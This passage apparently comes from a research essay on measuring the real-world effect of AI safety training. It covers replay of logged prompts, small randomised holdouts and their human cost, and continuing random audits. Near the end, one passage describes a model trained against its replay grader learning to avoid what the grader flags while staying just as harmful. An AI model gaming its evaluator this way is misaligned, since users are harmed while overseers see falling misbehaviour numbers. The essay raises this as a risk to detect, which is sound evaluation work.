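The second benchmark uses coding agents' attempts to fix real software problems, with 2,000 log rows and 100 randomised labels. The reward combines whether the fix works with the size and focus of the change. The learned representation beat the better of the log-only and pooled methods by 0.0039 when the reward ignored whether the fix worked, but did worse by 0.0415 when success had its full weight. The representation came from statistics about the changes, such as their size, which are much better at predicting whether a fix looks tidy than whether it works.

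A safety developer could make the same mistake by learning features from plentiful thumbs-up ratings and then using them to predict rare harm. The features would no longer contain what determines the outcome, as happens when a balancing penalty removes a confounder. Jin and Syrgkanis recommend a live randomised test before any deployment decision, whichever method does best in a benchmark.

### What replay leaves out

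A replayed response ends the conversation, so users never react to it. In the earlier example of distressed users, using the safety-trained model throughout lowered misbehaviour at the second turn by 3.4 points, partly because fewer users wrote an acute message. If a developer instead replays the second turn of the baseline's conversations, both models receive the same messages, 40% of which are acute. The baseline misbehaves in 4.6% of cases and the safety-trained model in 1.9%, a benefit of 2.7 points. Replay misses the other 0.7 points because these conversations contain the baseline's first replies, not the safety-trained model's, which would have calmed some users before the second turn.

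In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts when they simulated several turns. Simulating several turns could matter more for effects that build up over a long conversation, such as emotional reliance.

A language model can play the user, and the GPT-5.6 system card reports tests with deliberately difficult simulated users. In mental-health conversations, the share of acceptable messages rose from 82.0% with GPT-5.5 to 99.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, while in self-harm conversations it fell slightly, from 86.8% to 85.6%. To estimate an effect in deployment this way, a developer would first have to show that simulated users react to each model as real users do.

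Usage can also change because of the intervention. If a model becomes better at discussing grief, more grieving people may use it. If it refuses more often, some people may rephrase their requests and others may leave for a competitor. Old prompts don't reflect these reactions. A new tool or a news event can also change the traffic, which is why Williams and colleagues suggest replaying the most recent conversations.

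Uniform sampling can't measure very rare harms. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't measure behaviours less frequent than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues propose sampling risky prompts more often and correcting for this in the estimate. In the routing example, raising the share of sensitive prompts from 20% to 63%, then reweighting the results to match the real mix, would halve the number of replayed responses needed for the same precision. The gain would be greater for a harm concentrated in a smaller group of prompts, if the developer can identify that group.

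### A small random holdout

A randomised holdout captures much of what replay leaves out. The developer gives the safety-trained model to most users and keeps a random few on the baseline over the same period. Both groups experience the same news events and drift in traffic, and their outcomes include later messages, complaints and decisions to stop using the product. Randomising by user instead of by message keeps each person's conversations with one model, so the comparison also includes effects that build up over time.

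Randomising means some users get worse responses. The table shows the trade-off in the routing example if the developer randomises all 100,000 prompts. It assumes the prompts are independent.

| Share given the baseline | Standard error (points) | Expected extra bad responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.33 | 6 |
| 5% | 0.15 | 32 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 64 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 320 |

A 5% holdout would easily detect the 0.64-point benefit. Increasing it to 50% would cut the standard error to about a third but cause ten times as many extra bad responses.

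For rare harms, one might expect the human cost of an experiment to grow, since it needs far more traffic. It doesn't. If n is the number of conversations per model from the earlier sample-size formula, the expected number of extra bad responses in the baseline group is

n × (p₀ − p₁) = 7.85 × (p₀ + p₁) / (p₀ − p₁)

Withholding safety training from the holdout causes extra bad responses. If the two groups are the same size, the number of extra bad responses needed to detect the training's effect depends only on the ratio of the groups' rates of bad responses. Detecting a 50% reduction takes about 24, whether the harm occurs once in a thousand conversations or once in a million. A 20% reduction takes about 71, and a 10% reduction about 149. If the safety-trained group is much larger than the holdout, a 50% reduction takes about 16.

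Whether 24 is acceptable depends on the harm. For calculator hacking, it is trivial. For encouragement of suicide, it could mean preventable deaths, and a developer would need a very strong reason to withhold a measure it believes works.

Medical researchers usually justify withholding a treatment by genuine uncertainty about whether it works. Replay can remove much of that uncertainty. If the safety-trained model gives far fewer harmful responses to the same prompts, it is hard to defend withholding it from some users only to confirm this. But a safety measure can also do harm that replay can't detect. For example, people in distress who receive a cautious, scripted reply may stop talking and not seek help elsewhere. If that is a serious possibility, giving the measure to everyone is also an experiment on users, and researchers can't learn much from it without a comparison group.

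Some designs reduce the risk to users. If a release will take two weeks anyway, the developer can choose at random who gets it first, so that nobody waits longer because of the study. The holdout group can keep other protections, such as filters and crisis hotlines. The developer can compare two versions of the measure instead of comparing one version with no measure, and can agree in advance to stop as soon as the benefit or harm is clear. Assigning models at random also disrupts users' work, and Jin and Syrgkanis give this as the reason such experiments stay small.

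### Continuing random audits

It is risky for a developer to stop running holdouts after several have agreed with replay. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) explains why by studying companies that use offline tests to decide which changes to release without an A/B test, a randomised comparison on live users. For this to be safe, the change in the test score must predict the change in the real outcome, and a company can learn whether it does only from past changes for which it measured both.

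An accurate measurement can still be a poor predictor of the outcome that matters. Schultzberg analysed 183 headline experiments from the news site Upworthy, with a language model rating how clearly each headline said what the reader would get. The ratings were precise, but differences in them explained only about 2% of the variation in the headlines' true effects on clicks. A decision rule fitted to these data sent every headline to an A/B test. The weak relationship isn't very surprising, since clarity and clicks are different goals, but a developer could likewise be wrong to assume that fewer flagged responses mean fewer people harmed.

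The relationship between test scores and real effects can also break down later. Once a company releases the most promising changes based on test scores alone, it no longer measures their real effects. Schultzberg simulated a customer-support agent whose largest improvements in test scores suddenly stopped bringing proportionate improvements for customers. The decision rule was supposed to ensure that at most 10% of the released changes were useless or harmful. After the break, the figure was 31%, or about 6 of the 19 changes released in each period.

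The company still ran A/B tests on changes with middling scores, but by monitoring those it detected the break in only 1.7% of simulated runs. When it also ran A/B tests on a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have released untested, it detected the break in 96% of runs, typically within three or four periods. These audits can run alongside the release, so they needn't delay it.

Safety training is vulnerable to this kind of break. If a developer trains a model against the same grader that it uses for replay, the model may learn to avoid whatever the grader flags while remaining just as harmful to users. The replay results would then show misbehaviour falling with every release, with no sign of the problem.

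Schultzberg's decision rule itself is probably less useful here. Its running example has a history of 200 comparable changes, and few developers have made that many safety interventions of one kind. A developer with only a few major releases a year could keep a small holdout for every one instead of choosing which to audit. It could then randomly select which of its frequent small changes to audit, such as edits to the system prompt. Complaints and abandoned conversations are common enough for a small holdout to measure, but auditing the effect on a rare harm would take hundreds of thousands of conversations with the baseline.
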